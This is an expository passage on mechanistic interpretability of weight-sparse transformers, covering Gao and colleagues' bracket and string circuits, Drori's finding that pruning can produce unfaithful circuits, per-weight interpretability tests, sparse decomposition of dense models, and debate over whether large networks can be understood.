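The circuit doesn't account for everything its parts do. It uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes had the same meaning across all the training text.

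### Counting brackets by taking an average

Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model takes an average instead of counting the brackets.

One attention head has a channel that gives a positive number for each opening bracket. The head attends about equally to every token, so its output is the average of these numbers over the text so far. A second head closes the list with two brackets if this average is above a threshold.

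The following cases show how the method works and where it should fail. In each case, every opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text so far | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens | 0.10 | one bracket | one bracket |
| Nested list, 2 in 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list, 2 in 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
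| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket, 2 in 12 | 0.17 | two | one |

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the mechanism and then produced them in the complete model, not just in the circuit. On long nested lists, the model failed more often to give the second bracket as the average fell. Dense models of similar ability had the same trouble with long lists, so the discovery was useful for other models too.

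A person who understood the circuit could make these predictions without calculating anything, which Slack and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't do for a much smaller network. But the researchers first simplified the circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up two of the remaining numbers to compensate. They acknowledge that this can hide real complications. Their description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges between them.

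The researchers worked through only one more circuit, for remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. The researchers say they are confident about the string circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, but say only that they believe their account of this one. They spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks may well be harder to understand.

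### One task and the whole model

A person who follows the string circuit has not simulated the model, because the model gives a probability to each of 2,048 tokens after any text, while the circuit only chooses between two closing quotation marks in one kind of text. For example, the circuit can't be used to predict what comes after "for i in".

To get the full model's output, she would have to use all of its non-zero weights. At 10 seconds per weight, a sparse model with 10 million non-zero weights would take her more than three years per token. Even if she could skip three quarters of the multiplications because they involved a unit at zero, each token would take over nine months. She can therefore simulate the string circuit but not the whole model, and finding interpretable circuits in a network does not show that anyone can step through the whole network.

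Larger models make this gap wider. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. But when they made the model larger without adding non-zero weights, it predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that AI chips are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and can't efficiently skip zeros scattered among them. A person can skip the zeros easily, so the work by hand does not increase in proportion to the computing. But the extra computing makes the method impractical for training the most capable models, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to catch up.

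The researchers therefore tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate values in each model into values in the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the mark in related ways, although the researchers tried only two such changes and call the results preliminary.

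### Circuits that pruning may have invented

Even for a single task, the pruned circuit may not do what the original model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third, telling questions from statements, the advantage was smaller and appeared in only some models.

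Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The model had no reason to learn this, but the program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. By choosing which nodes to remove, the program had apparently assembled a circuit for a skill the model did not have.

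Some nodes also changed roles when the model was pruned. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the original model its value at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. A reader who correctly understood the pruned circuit would therefore have been wrong about the original model.

The most telling test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, the two names were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the names were of the same sex. The original model gave it an average of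 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a better method.

One reader suggested that a false circuit can arise because a program that ablates many nodes at once can pick a set whose effects happen to cancel out in a way that produces the right answer. The reader proposed also ablating random or deliberately difficult sets of nodes, a test that a false circuit would be less likely to pass.

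The criticism applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' own circuits. Drori mostly set unused nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, which sets them to their average values, but concedes that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would also have left about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, which is a lot for choosing between two words. Gao and colleagues checked their three circuits by changing individual nodes, and their predictions about long lists held in the unpruned model. But they too say that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, the strictest test. It requires, among other things, that a node labelled irrelevant can take any of its normal values, not just its average, without affecting the answer.

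Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. But if a circuit can be small because of how the search was done, the number of edges alone is a poor measure of progress. A circuit must be small enough for a person to follow and must also predict what the whole model does on inputs the search never used.

### What a single weight is for

We can also study the parts of a sparse model without first choosing a task. Lipton's decomposability requires every parameter to have an intuitive meaning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested a version of this requirement one weight at a time.

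Their program sets a weight to zero and records the passages in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. It gives those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

The program then scores each rule. It measures how much of the damage disappears if the weight is restored only where the rule holds (the recovery), and how much disappears if it is restored only where the rule does not hold (the inverse). The score is

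score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 40 units. Restoring the weight only on tokens where its rule holds leaves 4 units of that increase, so the recovery is 0.90. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves 34 units, so the inverse is 0.15. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which here is 0.85. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds for no more than half of the tokens. The limit on tokens excludes the rule "always", which would otherwise pass with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A random rule that held half the time would score about 0.5.

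A rule might fit the text it came from by luck, so the researchers also tested it on new text. In the strictest version of this test, a weight counts as interpretable only if its average score over ten further samples is high and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes the strictest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
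| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the non-zero weights that the researchers sampled. Their abstract gives a different figure for sparse models, 12 to 31%, which lies between the last two columns. The researchers do not explain how they arrived at it. A conference abstract for the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These figures match the single check on new text. The last column is the safest to rely on because a lucky choice of text affects it least. It also shows the largest relative advantage for sparse models.

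By that measure, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in either sparse model have no reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights, which are trivially interpretable because they do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of parameters have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because a bank could make the same claim about its loan score by adding a million inputs with zero weights.

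The true share of interpretable weights may be higher than the table shows, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit matters when the text is still inside an open string. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use eight earlier tokens. Pass rates also depended on the choice of language model. On an easier version of the test, they varied by as much as 30 percentage points across four language models, but the sparse models had higher pass rates than the dense ones with all four.

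A bigger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the test covers when a weight matters but not what it computes. The weight of 2 on late payments in the loan score would easily pass with the rule "the applicant has paid late", but that rule leaves out whether late payments help or hurt the applicant, and by how much. An intuitive explanation of the weight, in Lipton's sense, would include both. The results are therefore evidence for one part of decomposability, in a minority of the weights.

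### Splitting up models that already exist

Since nobody is likely to train a leading model with sparse weights, later work has looked for sparse parts in dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published a method for this in August. It replaces a dense grid of weights, W, with two sparse grids:

W ≈ A × B

A new layer of units sits between A and B. Each unit computes a weighted sum of a few inputs, using the weights in A, and passes the result to a few outputs, using the weights in B. A unit with three inputs and two outputs has only five connections to follow, whereas a unit in the original grid may have thousands. Researchers can then rank the new units by their effect on a task, keep the top ones, and ablate the rest, as in any search for a circuit.

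The method does not require training a separate network for a single grid. Yan and colleagues report that it reproduced the original model's behaviour as well as rival methods did, using less than 1% of the data. Its circuits also had fewer connections for the same performance on a task.

They applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one grid of weights there. They replaced all 48 grids in the attention and neuron layers only in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, and had to adjust the new weights afterwards because small errors added up. The result for the larger model therefore shows that one of its steps has a sparser approximation, but doesn't show that a person could follow the whole computation.

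The product of A and B also only approximates W, so a person who works through the new units is working through a substitute for the original model, though a much closer one than a decision tree. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), question whether replacement parts are always necessary. They found that the ordinary neurons of dense language models gave circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a model's internal values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

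### Whether anyone could understand a large network

A person would need thousands of years per token to carry out the forward pass of a large model such as Mistral Large 4, and none of this research is meant to make that possible. Researchers disagree about whether people could understand such a model in some shorter way.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for compact mechanisms inside these models is a mistake, because it rests on a flawed assumption and years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They begin with Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, until then its main approach.

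A laboratory's loss of confidence in one method is weak evidence about other methods, and the essay appeared six months before the work on sparse transformers. The bracket circuit is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, since researchers learned something new from it about how a model behaves. But it comes from a small model trained to have simple circuits, and Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

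They still ultimately aim to understand a model's computations completely. They propose building a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, hoping that the same kinds of circuit appear in dense models of every size. The shared weakness on long lists gives this some support. In *Interpreting LM Parameters*, the company Goodfire is also trying to reverse-engineer language models, by dividing their parameters into simple components. A reader of a forum post on that work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, doubted that much in transformers is sparse. But the reader thought small transformers might still have complete explanations that people can understand, because the world they describe probably has such explanations.

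The obvious difficulty is scaling to larger circuits. When Leo Gao announced the sparse transformers on the Alignment Forum (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. There might also be a great many circuits. If a large model had a million and each took one researcher-day, one person would need about 4,500 working years to study them all. A thousand people could finish in under five years, but no one person could read the whole result. Gao and colleagues expect that researchers may need AI systems to make sense of the larger circuits.

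Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model to match a leading dense one only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would take fewer resources than matching it on everything. It would leave most of the dense model unexplained, but it could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Partial findings can be useful. In the test with wolves and huskies, explanations helped people notice that the classifier relied on snow, even though they hadn't followed its whole computation.

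Partial understanding is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Someone who knows the bracket circuit can predict that the model will fail on long lists, but she cannot rule out other weaknesses in the parts she has not studied. Similarly, finding a circuit for deception would be important, but failing to find one might only mean that the search had covered the wrong cases or, as Drori's results suggest, had produced a circuit that the model does not use.

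ARC wants to explain the whole network but would leave the explanation to an algorithm, so its plan doesn't need mechanisms to be compact. The objection that large models have no compact mechanisms therefore has little force against the plan. But ARC doesn't yet have such an explanation even for its 432-parameter network.

If ARC succeeded, a bank could learn from its network's weights how often the network would wrongly refuse a loan, including in situations that had never come up. This could help a refused applicant, because the bank might fix the network or stop using it. But she still could not work through the network's computation in her own case, and would have to trust the algorithm that processed the explanation for her.
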